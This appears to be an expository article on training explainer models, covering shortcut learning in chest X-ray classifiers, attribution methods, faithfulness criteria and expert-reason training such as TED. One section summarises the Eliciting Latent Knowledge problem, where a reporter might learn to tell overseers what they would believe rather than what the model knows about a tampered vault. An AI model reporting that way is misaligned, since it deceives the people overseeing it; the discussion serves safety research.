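# Learning explanations from data: how explainers are trained and tested, and how they compare with expert-written and post-hoc explanations

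## What it means to learn an explanation from data

Machine-learning models classify X-rays, score loan applications and sort text, but most return an answer without a reason. People who need the reason can ask a domain expert or run a hand-designed procedure on the model. They can also learn an explanation from data, which means training a second model to output the explanation. The second model's explanations depend on what it learns from and on what they are supposed to describe.

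*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) studied a neural network that detects pneumothorax, a condition in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall and the lung collapses. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. The network was trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain. The team then labelled the test films for drains and measured the network's AUC, the probability that it scores a random film with the disease above a random film without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall AUC of 0.87 hid this gap because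 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain. The network therefore did worse on patients who had not yet been treated, and an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found the same pattern, with an AUC of 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without in one of its experiments.

Suppose the network flags a new patient and the doctor on duty wants to know why. A radiologist can look at the film and write that the edge of the lung shows as a thin line, with no lung tissue beyond it. A post-hoc method is a hand-designed procedure applied to a model after training. It can hide each patch of the film in turn, record how far the network's score falls, and colour the patches accordingly. A trained explainer takes the film, and possibly the numbers inside the network, and produces a heatmap or a sentence directly, because it has been trained to. *WeNLEX*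 (Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira, 2026) presents an explainer that writes a sentence for every diagnosis a chest X-ray classifier predicts.

### Three things an explanation can be about

The explanation "because there is a chest drain" could be a claim about the data, about how an expert reasons, or about what the network computed, and it can be true of one and false of another.

The explanation is true of the data, because in this collection a drain goes with the label "pneumothorax" whether or not any network uses that pattern. Such patterns may have nothing to do with disease. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) pooled X-rays from two hospital systems, one with pneumonia on 34.2% of its X-rays and the other on 1.2%. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

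The sentence is false as an account of expert reasoning. A radiologist looks for the air and the lung edge, and to her a drain is mostly evidence that a colleague has already made the diagnosis. If the lung has since re-expanded, she will write that there is no pneumothorax, and she will have no reason to offer for the network's flag because she disagrees with it.

We need separate evidence that the sentence is true of the network's computation. The gap in AUC suggests that it is, but treated and untreated patients may differ in other ways too. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) gives stronger evidence, reporting that classifier confidence was consistently higher on films with a drain, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) produced the effect on purpose by training a network on films in which 75% of the pneumothorax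 cases had a drain and 75% of the other cases had none. The network's AUC was 0.995 on test films where drain and pneumothorax were both present or both absent, but 0.23 on films where only one was present. So in roughly three out of four comparisons on the latter films, it ranked a patient with a drain and no pneumothorax above a patient with a pneumothorax and no drain. There were only 100 test films, though the result barely changed over ten training runs.

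The data do not determine which pattern a network uses. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that a training objective usually has many solutions that do equally well but rely on different concepts. So two pneumothorax classifiers with the same accuracy may need different explanations, one about the drain and one about the lung edge, even though the X-rays and the radiologist's report are identical for both.

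*Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes predictive accuracy, which is how well a model fits the relationships in the data, from descriptive accuracy, which is how well an interpretation captures what the model has learned. Descriptive accuracy is close to what most of the literature calls faithfulness. The explanation "this network follows the drain", if correct, has high descriptive accuracy. It is useless for diagnosing the patient, but an engineer needs it before the network goes into a hospital.

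### Explainers, activations and sparse autoencoders

An explainer is a model trained to output explanations, and the target model is the model whose predictions or internals it explains. Some explainers have no target model. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) describes methods that select the part of an input that matters for a label. The same mathematics applies whether the label follows the distribution of the real data or comes from a trained model, but the selection explains the data in the first case and the model in the second.

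The training signal, which is whatever the explainer is rewarded for matching or predicting, largely determines what the explanations are about. An explainer rewarded for reproducing radiologists' sentences learns to write like a radiologist, and it will still describe lung edges when the network it is explaining relies on the chest drain.

An activation is the list of numbers that a neural network holds at one layer and position while it processes an input. DenseNet-121, the network in several of these X-ray studies, condenses each film to 1,024 numbers just before its output layer. An activation can hold information that hardly shows in the output. When Kina and Petersen rescaled the scores of their drain-following network separately for films with and without a drain, its AUC on the conflicting films rose from 0.23 to 0.73, so the network still held evidence of the disease. Fel and colleagues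 distinguish what a network represents from what it relies on for its output. An explainer that reads activations can easily report that the network relied on something it only represented.

Individual numbers in an activation rarely correspond to anything a person could name. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation $a$ as a sum of a few learned features:

$$a \approx b + \sum_i f_i(a)\, d_i$$

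Here $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is a learned direction and $f_i(a)$ is the strength of feature $i$ on this input. Training penalises reconstruction error and the use of many features at once, so most strengths are zero for any given film. One feature might be active on films with tubes, another on films with enlarged hearts. The features are unnamed, so a person or an automated method still has to work out what each one responds to. Fel and colleagues used an SAE to automate the search for spurious concepts on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford.

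### LIME, SHAP and gradient saliency

LIME fits a simple model to the target model's behaviour around one input. For an image, it makes many copies with random patches blanked out, records the target model's score for each copy, and fits a linear formula $g(z) = w_0 + \sum_i w_i z_i$, where $z_i$ is 1 if patch $i$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fit. The weights $w_i$ are the explanation. A large positive weight on a patch means that hiding it tends to lower the score.

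SHAP takes its rule from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a payoff among players. Let $v(S)$ be the target model's expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. Feature $i$, out of $d$ features in all, receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

which is the average change it makes over every order in which the features could arrive. With invented numbers: let the score be 0.1 with nothing known, 0.8 with the drain alone, 0.2 with the lung edge alone and 0.9 with both. The drain adds 0.7 whichever comes first and the lung edge adds 0.1, so the SHAP values are 0.7 and 0.1. They sum to the difference between 0.9 and 0.1, as SHAP values always do.

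"Expected output when only some features are known" has two readings. The interventional reading varies the unknown features independently of the known ones, while the observational reading keeps the correlations found in the data. If a network uses only the drain, the lung edge gets zero credit under the interventional reading but some under the observational reading, because a visible lung edge makes a drain more likely. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither reading is right in general and that the choice depends on the application. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) states that only interventional values confine credit to features the model uses. Two people can therefore report "SHAP values" for the same prediction but mean different quantities.

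Gradient saliency measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed very slightly. It is fast because it computes the derivative of the score with respect to every pixel in one backward pass through the network. Grad-CAM, a common variant, takes the gradient at an intermediate layer and produces a coarser map.

These methods often disagree about the same network. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) measured how strongly each method concentrated its attribution on the chest. For their convolutional network, Grad-CAM and SHAP agreed fairly well (correlations of 0.66 to 0.79), while LIME agreed only weakly with either. For a vision transformer, LIME and SHAP agreed with each other but not with Grad-CAM. They also found that the peak of the convolutional network's Grad-CAM map fell inside the area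 radiologists had outlined for 57.5% of findings, compared with 88.8% for radiologists marking the same films. That comparison measures agreement with radiologists, so a map that peaked on a chest drain would count as a miss even if the network had used only the drain.

### Why train an explainer

Gradient saliency dates from 2013, LIME from 2016 and SHAP from 2017, although IME had already applied Shapley values to predictions in 2009. Networks that learn to pick out the important features in one pass appeared in 2017 and 2018. *TED* (Hind, Wei and colleagues, 2019) proposed training on experts' reasons. Text explainers that use a classifier's internal states, such as *CAuSE* (2025), are newer.

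Learning explanations from data is appealing partly because expert time is expensive. According to Rio-Torto and colleagues, the only dataset of written explanations for chest X-ray classification is MIMIC-NLE, whose 38,003 pairs of image and explanation were extracted automatically from existing reports using rules. Hind and colleagues are less worried about cost, citing earlier work in which people who were already labelling data could add a reason with little extra effort. That seems right for a dataset that is labelled once. It does not help much with explaining a particular model's mistakes, because each new model makes different ones and a radiologist cannot tell from the X-ray why a model made an error.

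Hand-built methods don't need experts, but they rely on their designers' assumptions. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 existing methods, including LIME and SHAP, all work by simulating the removal of features. They differ in how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they measure, and how they summarise each feature's influence. Recombining these choices produced more than 60 further methods, and nothing in the target model determines which to use. How a method removes features matters because a film with a blank square may resemble nothing in the target model's training data, and Jethani and colleagues warn that the model's output on such inputs can be unpredictable. Training an explainer does not eliminate assumptions, but it moves many of them into the choice of training signal, where researchers can at least test them against data.

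A trained explainer is also faster than SHAP or LIME. An image cut into 50 patches has about $10^{15}$ possible subsets, so SHAP has to estimate from a sample, and it has to do this again for every image. LIME also starts over each time. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes both as simple models fitted to predict a complicated one within a small region, so both already involve some learning, one input at a time. An explainer learns once, from many inputs, and then explains each new input in a single pass.

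### Four training signals

- Human explanations teach an explainer which reasons experts give and in what words. In *TED*, every training example carries a reason alongside its label, and the model learns to predict both.
- Task labels teach it which parts of an input are enough to predict the answer, with no written explanations at all. Jethani and colleagues trained a network this way to select the regions of a chest X-ray that indicate an enlarged heart.
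- Results of existing methods, such as SHAP values computed slowly in advance, teach it to reproduce the same output quickly. It inherits whatever assumptions the method contains.
- Activations can teach it to express what the target model holds internally. *CAuSE* feeds a classifier's hidden states to a language model and trains it with a loss meant to tie the text to the causes of the prediction.

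An explainer can learn from several of these at once. WeNLEX uses only five human-written sentences per diagnosis, which keep its text close to a radiologist's style. It also learns by turning each generated sentence back into an image, running the classifier on that image, and comparing the activations and prediction with those for the original X-ray. Rio-Torto and colleagues argue that this makes the text faithful, whereas imitating annotations makes it merely plausible. Their results are mixed. When they masked the region each explanation referred to, the classifier changed its decision 97.6% of the time for a baseline trained entirely on human explanations, and 91.5% or 95.7% of the time for the two main versions of WeNLEX. The baseline was explaining a different classifier, so these figures are not directly comparable, but they do not support the idea that text trained on human explanations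 must be less faithful.

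## What a learned explanation must satisfy

Suppose a network flags a chest X-ray for pneumothorax and an explainer outputs "because of the drain". That explanation must meet several separate requirements, and it can meet most of them while failing one badly.

### Sufficiency

Let $x$ be the input, $y$ the output that needs explaining, and $x_S$ the part of the input that the explanation points to. The explanation is sufficient if

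$$p(y \mid x_S) = p(y \mid x)$$

so that seeing only $x_S$ is as good for predicting $y$ as seeing everything. Jethani and colleagues look for the smallest $S$ that meets this condition. Size matters because the whole input is always sufficient, as *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) points out.

Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent fair coin flips, and $y$ is 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise. The explanation "because of $x_1$" is insufficient because $p(y=1 \mid x_1)$ is 0.5 whichever way the first coin lands, while the two flips together determine $y$.

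Exact equality is too strict for most real models, so researchers relax it. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks* fixes the features in $S$, draws the others at random given those, and requires the model's predicted class to stay the same with probability at least $\delta$. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) requires the model's average output with $S$ fixed to lie within $\epsilon$ of its output on the full input. It also defines $S$ as necessary when averaging out the features in $S$ brings the output within $\epsilon$ of its baseline, which is the average output with no features fixed. Features can be sufficient without being necessary. For example, if a network flags any film that shows a drain or a lung edge, then on a film with both, the drain is sufficient but not necessary, because the network would still flag the film for the lung edge.

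### No encoding

A selector chooses $S$ after seeing the whole input, so the choice itself can reveal the label. For example, a selector for images of handwritten digits could pick the third pixel of the top row whenever the image shows a 3, the fourth whenever it shows a 4, and so on. These pixels are black in every image, so their values give no information about the digit. But a predictor trained alongside the selector can learn which digit each pixel position stands for and classify every image correctly. Jethani and colleagues found that a published method reached 96.0% accuracy on digits from a single selected pixel.

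To rule this out, the fact that the selector chose $S$ must add nothing to the values it chose:

$$p(y \mid x_S,\ \text{selector chose } S) = p(y \mid x_S)$$

In the digit example, the left side is 1 for the correct digit and the right side is about 0.1. A truly sufficient selection cannot encode, because the full input would add nothing to it. The problem arises when sufficiency is measured with a predictor trained on the selector's own choices, because that predictor estimates the left side.

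Text leaves even more room for encoding. *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal* (2026) proves that $p(y \mid x)$ is a sufficient summary of $x$ for predicting $y$, and that it can be computed from any other sufficient summary. The theorem is about encoders, and an explainer that may output anything is an encoder. If we reward it for being sufficient and as brief as possible, its best output is a prediction such as "pneumothorax, 94% likely", with no explanation of why.

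### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an interpretation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process and plausible if it convinces people. If a network detects a collapsed lung from the chest drain used to treat it, "there is a drain" is a faithful explanation but an implausible one, and "a thin lung edge is visible" is plausible but unfaithful. They worry most about settings such as a courtroom, where a judge might mistake a convincing explanation of a reoffending score for a faithful one.

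An explanation can help users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust predictions shown with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

They conclude that people cannot judge faithfulness or supply labels for it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. If this is right, no dataset of human explanations can be used to train an explainer directly for faithfulness.

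The claim holds for most models in use, but it is too strong for models with a planted shortcut. When Kina and Petersen trained a network to follow drains, for example, they knew much of the right answer in advance.

Faithfulness also has no agreed formula. An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes, so it must leave something out, and critics can nearly always find an input on which it is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want faithfulness measured by degree, for a particular model and task or for a particular region of inputs.

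### Simulatability and readability

An explanation is simulatable if it helps a reader predict what the target model will do. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a test that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in 2017, in which people see an input and its explanation and guess the model's decision. An explanation that simply states the decision would pass, so it is safer to ask about new inputs. If $e$ explains the output of model $f$ on one input, and $r$ is the reader's guess about another input $x'$, we want

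$$\Pr[r(x', e) = f(x')] > \Pr[r(x') = f(x')]$$

Feature attributions can easily fail to show how a model will behave on other inputs. Suppose a network counts a drain only when the patient was lying down. The attribution "Drain: 0.7" may be correct for one such film, but a reader who relies on it will wrongly expect the network to flag an upright film with a drain. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that a list of attributions does not by itself provide a way to predict the output for an input.

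Readability means that the intended reader can understand the explanation. DenseNet-121's 1,024 final activations determine its prediction exactly, but nobody can understand them. Readability has no formula because it depends on the audience. Murdoch and colleagues give the example of genomics, where a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want a different interpretation of the same model.

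### Privileged information

An explanation meant to describe the target model should contain information that nobody could infer from the input and output alone. If two networks give the same film the same score for different reasons, an explainer that receives only the film and the score will write the same explanation for both, so an explanation that gives one network's reason will be wrong about the other.

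The explainer therefore needs access to the model's activations or to its outputs on other inputs. Access alone is not enough, because an explainer can ignore the activations it receives. The requirement applies only to claims about a model, so a radiologist explaining a diagnosis needs no privileged information about any network.

### Two features that always agree

A good score on the training data does not secure these requirements. Let $x_1$ be 1 if a film shows a drain and $x_2$ be 1 if it shows a lung edge, and suppose the two agree on every training film. Four rules fit the data perfectly:

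| Drain $x_1$ | Lung edge $x_2$ | Label | Drain only | Edge only | Both needed | Either enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | never seen | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | never seen | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The explanations "because of $x_1$" and "because of $x_2$" are both sufficient, as small as possible, free of encoding, and equally easy to read. But only the first is true of a network that follows the drain.

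The same thing happens with weights. If a model computes the score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$, then on these films only the sum $w_1 + w_2$ matters. The weights (4, 0), (0, 4), (2, 2) and (10, −6) give the same loss, though with the last pair a lung edge counts as evidence against a pneumothorax. Gradient descent from zero ends with equal weights, because the two gradients are equal at every step. A penalty on squared weights also favours equal weights, while a penalty on absolute values is the same for the first three pairs. The starting point and the penalty therefore determine the explanation, and more films of the same kind would not change it.

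Films on which the features disagree would help. Learning about the disease from them requires correct labels, but learning about the network only requires running it on them. For the network, we can make such films by editing out the drain, though the edited films may look unlike anything it was trained on.

### Similar accuracy for different reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, built a dataset with this ambiguity from five-by-five-pixel images in four colours. Images in one class followed two rules, and images in the other class followed neither. The first rule was that the four corners had the same colour, and the second was that the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. With ordinary training, networks learned the corner rule on every restart, but the researchers were able to make networks switch between the two rules.

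They then added a penalty to the loss:

$$\lambda \sum_{n,d} \left( A_{nd}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk} \right)^2$$

Here $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ for example $n$, and $A_{nd}$ is 1 if the network should not depend on input $d$. With the corners marked this way, the network learned the top-row rule, which took about 1,000 marked examples, or only 50 if every training batch included some of them.

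The method can also search for alternatives when nobody knows the rules. Ross and colleagues trained a network, marked the inputs with the largest gradients, and trained another network with a penalty for relying on those inputs. The second network used the top row. The third could use neither rule and did badly, although they warn that its accuracy may be misleading because the penalty had become so strong. They repeated this on newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, and the words that mattered changed between rounds. Training accuracy mostly stayed high, but test accuracy was unstable. They claim only that such models have similar accuracies.

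Small gradients alone are weak evidence that a network has begun to base its predictions on different features, because the penalty shrinks gradients directly. A test on handwritten digits is more convincing. Each training image had a grey square in a corner whose shade depended on the digit, and in the test images the shade was random. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training and 55% in testing, against 96% on a standard test set without squares. Penalising gradients on the squares brought test accuracy back to that level. Validation data with the same squares would not have revealed the problem, so Ross and colleagues advise setting $\lambda$ by balancing the two parts of the loss. They leave a domain expert to decide which of the resulting models makes predictions for the right reasons.

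### Recovering the factors behind the data

Experts usually explain in terms of factors such as heart size or exposure, not pixels. A representation that gives each factor its own number is called disentangled. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that such a representation cannot be learned from unlabelled data, such as X-ray films without annotations, unless further assumptions are made.

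Their theorem applies to two or more statistically independent factors $z_1, \dots, z_d$, with density $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. It states that there are infinitely many one-to-one maps $f$ for which $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, even though each output of $f$ changes with every factor almost everywhere.

Suppose heart size $z_1$ and exposure $z_2$ are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution. Define

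$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

$u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent and standard normal. A process that starts from them, recovers $z_1$ and $z_2$, and then produces the film would generate the same films equally often, so no one can tell from the films whether the true factors are "heart size" and "exposure" or their sum and difference. The normal distribution keeps the example simple, but the theorem also covers other distributions, such as the uniform.

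The result assumes that the learner sees only the inputs and that the process generating them can be anything. Locatello and colleagues expect the theorem to extend to dependent factors but did not prove it. They also cite a 1994 result by Comon, which shows that independent, non-Gaussian factors can be recovered when the data are a linear mixture of them. A sparse autoencoder is closer to that case because it sums its features linearly. But its features are rarely independent and usually outnumber the dimensions, so Comon's result does not directly apply.

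Real data might still have enough structure for existing methods to work, so Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets with 50 random seeds per setting. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Measures that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, did not reliably identify the good models. When settings chosen on one dataset were used on another, they did at least as well as randomly chosen settings only 59.3% of the time. The experiments used small synthetic or staged image datasets and methods from 2018, so the figures are weak evidence about current models, but the theorem does not depend on them.

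### What the model computed and what a person would believe

Labels remove some of this ambiguity, but only where people can supply correct ones. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a vault that protects a diamond. A predictor takes video from a camera in the vault and a plan for operating the vault, and outputs the video that would follow. Some plans are too complicated for people to understand, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake that looks fine in the predicted video. To predict that video accurately, the predictor probably has to represent the swap in its internal state. Christiano and colleagues want to train a reporter, an explainer that reads this state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

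People can label the cases they understand. Two very different reporters fit those labels:

- The direct translator $R_T(z)$ reads the predictor's internal state $z$ and converts it into human terms.
- The human simulator $R_H(v, a)$ takes only the predicted video $v$ and the plan $a$, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

In every correctly labelled case, the person understood what happened, so their belief matches what the predictor represents and $R_T(z) = R_H(v,a)$. The two reporters give the same answers, so any loss computed from those answers is the same. The reporters differ only where a person would be fooled, and people cannot label those cases correctly. If a few such cases enter the training data with wrong labels, the human simulator reproduces the mistakes and gets the lower loss.

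This is the same problem as the drain and the lung edge, except that the two features that always agree are "what happened" and "what a person would think happened". It shows only that training could produce the human simulator, and Christiano and colleagues write that it isn't obvious whether gradient descent would find it. They also reject any method for which they can describe a single plausible failure, a much stricter standard than most people apply when they need an explainer for an existing classifier.

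Better data helps up to a point. A person who deliberately tampers with the camera can label the result correctly even when an onlooker would be fooled. But a reporter that makes the best possible inferences using human concepts would also fit those labels, while still missing tampering that relies on physics no human understands. AI assistants could extend what people understand, but perhaps not as efficiently as training extends what the predictor can represent.

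Another option is to add a penalty that favours the translator even when both reporters answer identically. Christiano and colleagues found a counterexample to each of these:

| What the penalty targets | Why it might favour the translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning | If the predictor is large enough, translating it is more complex still |
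| Computation time | The translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made | Simulating a person may be cheap on the training cases |
| Reading variables the predictor computes late | The simulator needs the predicted video, which comes last | It may be clear that people will be fooled before it is clear whether a theft takes place |
| Working with many different predictors | The simulator works with any predictor that outputs a video | A simulator can check for one particular predictor and output nonsense for the rest |

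They consider computation time more promising than the earlier ideas, because a well-chosen dataset might make the translator reliably faster. Later proposals had similar problems. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a human simulator scrambled so that nobody can adapt it to other tasks. This simulator escapes penalties on reporters that are useful for predicting people.

*ELK contest submission: route understanding through the human* proposes instead changing the architecture so that the predictor must work from the reporter's answers alone. A human simulator's answers leave out whatever people would miss, so the predictions would be worse and the two reporters would no longer have the same loss. The proposal requires training cases that the model can understand but people cannot. It also assumes that human concepts can express everything the predictor needs, and a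 reporter could encode extra information in the pattern of its answers.

### Data from several environments

Extra structure can also come from knowing where each example was collected. In *Learning explanations that are hard to vary*, Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues (2020) use "explanation" to mean the parameters of a trained model, not a sentence about it. They prefer parameters that fit the data from each environment separately over parameters that fit only the pooled data. They illustrate this with two second-hand books of chess puzzles, one with the solutions marked by red arrows and the other with handwritten answers. A learner could rely on the arrows in one and the handwriting in the other, but only learning chess would help with a third book.

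Ordinary training averages the gradients from all environments. Parascandolo and colleagues instead update a weight only if enough environments agree on its direction. With $d$ environments and a threshold $\tau$ between 0 and 1, their AND-mask keeps component $j$ of the average gradient if

$$\Bigl|\sum_{e} \mathrm{sign}\bigl([\nabla L_e]_j\bigr)\Bigr| \ge \tau d$$

and sets it to zero otherwise.

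Here is an invented example with two hospitals. Code the drain, the lung edge and the diagnosis as +1 or −1, and predict the diagnosis as $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, starting from zero weights. The lung edge agrees with the diagnosis on 80% of films at both hospitals. The drain agrees on 95% at hospital A. Hospital B leaves drains in after the lung has re-expanded, so there it agrees on only 25%. With half the mean squared error as the loss, the gradients are:

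| | Drain $w_1$ | Lung edge $w_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Hospital B | +0.5 | −0.6 |
| Average | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| After the AND-mask ($\tau = 1$) | 0 | −0.6 |

Averaging the two hospitals' gradients increases the weight on the drain, while the mask leaves it at zero. If the drain and the lung edge are independent given the diagnosis, ordinary training ends with weights of about 0.13 on the drain and 0.58 on the lung edge, and masked training ends with 0 and 0.6. The mask blocks the drain only because its gradient has opposite signs at the two hospitals. If the drain were merely less informative at hospital B, the signs would match at first and its weight would grow even with the mask.

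In their main experiment, Parascandolo and colleagues combined a complicated spiral pattern shared by all environments with simple shortcuts that differed between them. The AND-mask was the only method they tried that reached perfect test accuracy, although two of the others were designed to use environment labels. It also stopped a network from memorising random labels on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, when they treated each image as its own environment. They built the spiral data to have exactly the structure the mask exploits, and they say the mask is unlikely to be practical for every application. *SAND-mask* (2021) adds that a threshold requiring stricter agreement also creates more dead zones, regions where the mask blocks learning.

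The mask's result depends on what the model is trained to predict. If the model in the example predicts the output of a network that copies the drain, instead of the diagnosis, the gradients for the drain become −1 at both hospitals, while those for the lung edge become −0.54 and +0.3. The mask then keeps the drain and removes the lung edge. The same films and rule therefore give "lung edge" as an explanation of the disease and "drain" as an explanation of the network.

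## Training on explanations written by people

An explainer can learn from reasons written by experts, much as a classifier learns from labels. This method requires no access to a network's internals, and the explanations use the experts' vocabulary.

### Collecting the reasons

The first step is to gather inputs and labels and to ask whoever supplies each label to add a reason. The reasons need a fixed form:

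- Reason codes come from a short list, such as "insufficient salary" or "too much existing debt". They are easy to score because a predicted code is either right or wrong.
- Highlights mark the words or image regions that support the label. They cannot express a reason that depends on something missing from the input.
- Free text can express anything, but two people may word the same reason differently. Hind and colleagues give the example of "insufficient salary" and "salary too low", which a model would treat as unrelated.
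- Concept labels record facts that bear on the answer, such as whether a knee X-ray shows a bone spur.

The next step is to train one model to output both the label and the explanation. An ordinary classifier estimates $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of label $y$ given input $x$. Codella, Hind and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Meaningful Explanations*, add the explanation $e$:

$$p(y, e \mid x) = p(y \mid x)\, p(e \mid y, x)$$

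The last factor is the probability that an expert who gave this input the label $y$ would offer the reason $e$. To test the model, we hold back some explained examples and count how often its reasons match the experts'.

### TED: one class for each label and reason

The simplest version of TED (Teaching Explanations for Decisions) turns each pair of label and reason into a single class. Any classification algorithm can then learn these classes, and a final step splits the predicted class back into a label and a reason.

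Hind and colleagues tried this on about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit. The data recorded whether each borrower later fell at least 90 days behind on payments, but contained no explanations, so they generated some from two rules. Borrowers with at least 23 satisfactory accounts counted as good if their external risk score was at least 70 and they were using no more than 63% of their available credit. Borrowers with fewer accounts needed a score of at least 76 and could use up to 78%. Three invented applicants show how the classes arise:

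| Satisfactory accounts | Risk score | Credit used | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 75 | 40% | Good: meets the rule for 23 or more accounts |
| 30 | 65 | 40% | Delinquent: 23 or more accounts, score too low |
| 15 | 72 | 85% | Delinquent: under 23 accounts, score too low and too much credit used |

With two ways to be good and six ways to fail, there are eight classes instead of two.

Splitting a label into several classes can change the prediction. Suppose the model gives an applicant a probability of 0.45 for "good", 0.30 for "delinquent, score too low" and 0.25 for "delinquent, too much credit used". The most probable class is "good", although the two delinquent classes add up to 0.55. Summing the probabilities for each label before choosing a reason avoids this and corresponds to the two factors in the formula above.

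*Teaching AI to Explain its Decisions Using Embeddings and Multi-Task Learning* (2019), a later paper by the same group, replaced the combined classes with two other designs and tested both on datasets of skin lesions and smells. One is a multi-task network with separate outputs for the label and the explanation. The other is a nearest-neighbour method that learns a representation in which examples with similar labels or explanations lie close together, then copies the label and explanation from the closest training examples. The table gives the best result for each measure, so the label and explanation accuracies for these two datasets often come from different settings.

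| Task | Source of the explanations | Label accuracy without explanations | Label accuracy with explanations | Explanation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best tic-tac-toe move | Four programmed rules | 96.5% | 97.4% | 96.3% |
| Loan repayment | Two rules learned from the data | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| Type of skin lesion | 47 groups of similar-looking images, sorted by a non-expert | 70.5% | 73.3% | 44.7% |
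| Pleasantness of a smell (three levels) | 19 other ratings of the smell, averaged over 49 people | 52.2% | 65.2% | Measured as error instead |

The high accuracies are for synthetic explanations. In the loan data, the two rules predicted actual repayment only 72% of the time. TED needs reasons and labels to agree, so Hind and colleagues changed the labels that contradicted the rules, which must have been roughly 28% of them. The 99.6% accuracy therefore measures how well the model reproduced the rules, and is weak evidence of how well it would predict who repays. Hind and colleagues acknowledge that the way they generated the data may have inflated the accuracies.

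Explanations helped less on the other two tasks than they appear to in the table. For skin lesions, a nearest-neighbour method trained on labels alone reached 71.8%, and the 73.3% was the best result from more than 30 settings on 600 test images. About two thirds of the images in the collection were benign moles, so always answering "benign" would have scored nearly as well as the baseline. The smell test used only 69 molecules, and a nearest-neighbour method trained without explanations reached 60.9%. On the original 0 to 100 scale for pleasantness, a simple linear model without explanations had the smallest error.

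The people who annotated these datasets weren't explaining their own decisions. The skin-lesion groups record which images looked alike to one person, and the smell ratings describe how a molecule smells but not why anyone found it pleasant. The 11 photograph attributes that Codella and colleagues used to explain beauty ratings have the same limitation. The experiments show that models can learn to predict such annotations, but much less accurately when the annotations don't follow simple rules.

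### When most examples have no explanation

Organisations often have years of labelled decisions but no record of the reasons for them. Hind and colleagues suggest asking experts to explain a subset, choosing the most useful examples to ask about, or taking reasons from an outside source such as a medical website. A 2020 follow-up by Hind, Wei and Zhang, *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions*, proposes an algorithm for training on data where some explanations are missing, and reports that TED still works when many are missing.

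The formula for TED suggests a simple way to fill in a missing reason. We train a model on the applications that have explanations, then run it on a rejected application that has none. The model might give a probability of 0.5 to "approve", 0.3 to "reject, low salary" and 0.2 to "reject, too much debt". Because the lender rejected the application, we drop "approve" and rescale the other two to 0.6 and 0.4. We can then add the application to the training data with "low salary" as its reason, or with both reasons weighted by those probabilities. Either way, the new reason is the model's prediction of what the expert would have written, so any systematic mistake goes back into the training data.

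*Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge* (Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) fills the gap with an old rule system. Its explainer, JOEL, detects fraud in online payments. A neural network first predicts 12 concepts, such as "suspicious email" or "good customer history", and a final layer predicts fraud from them. Training minimises the combined error on the concepts and the fraud label.

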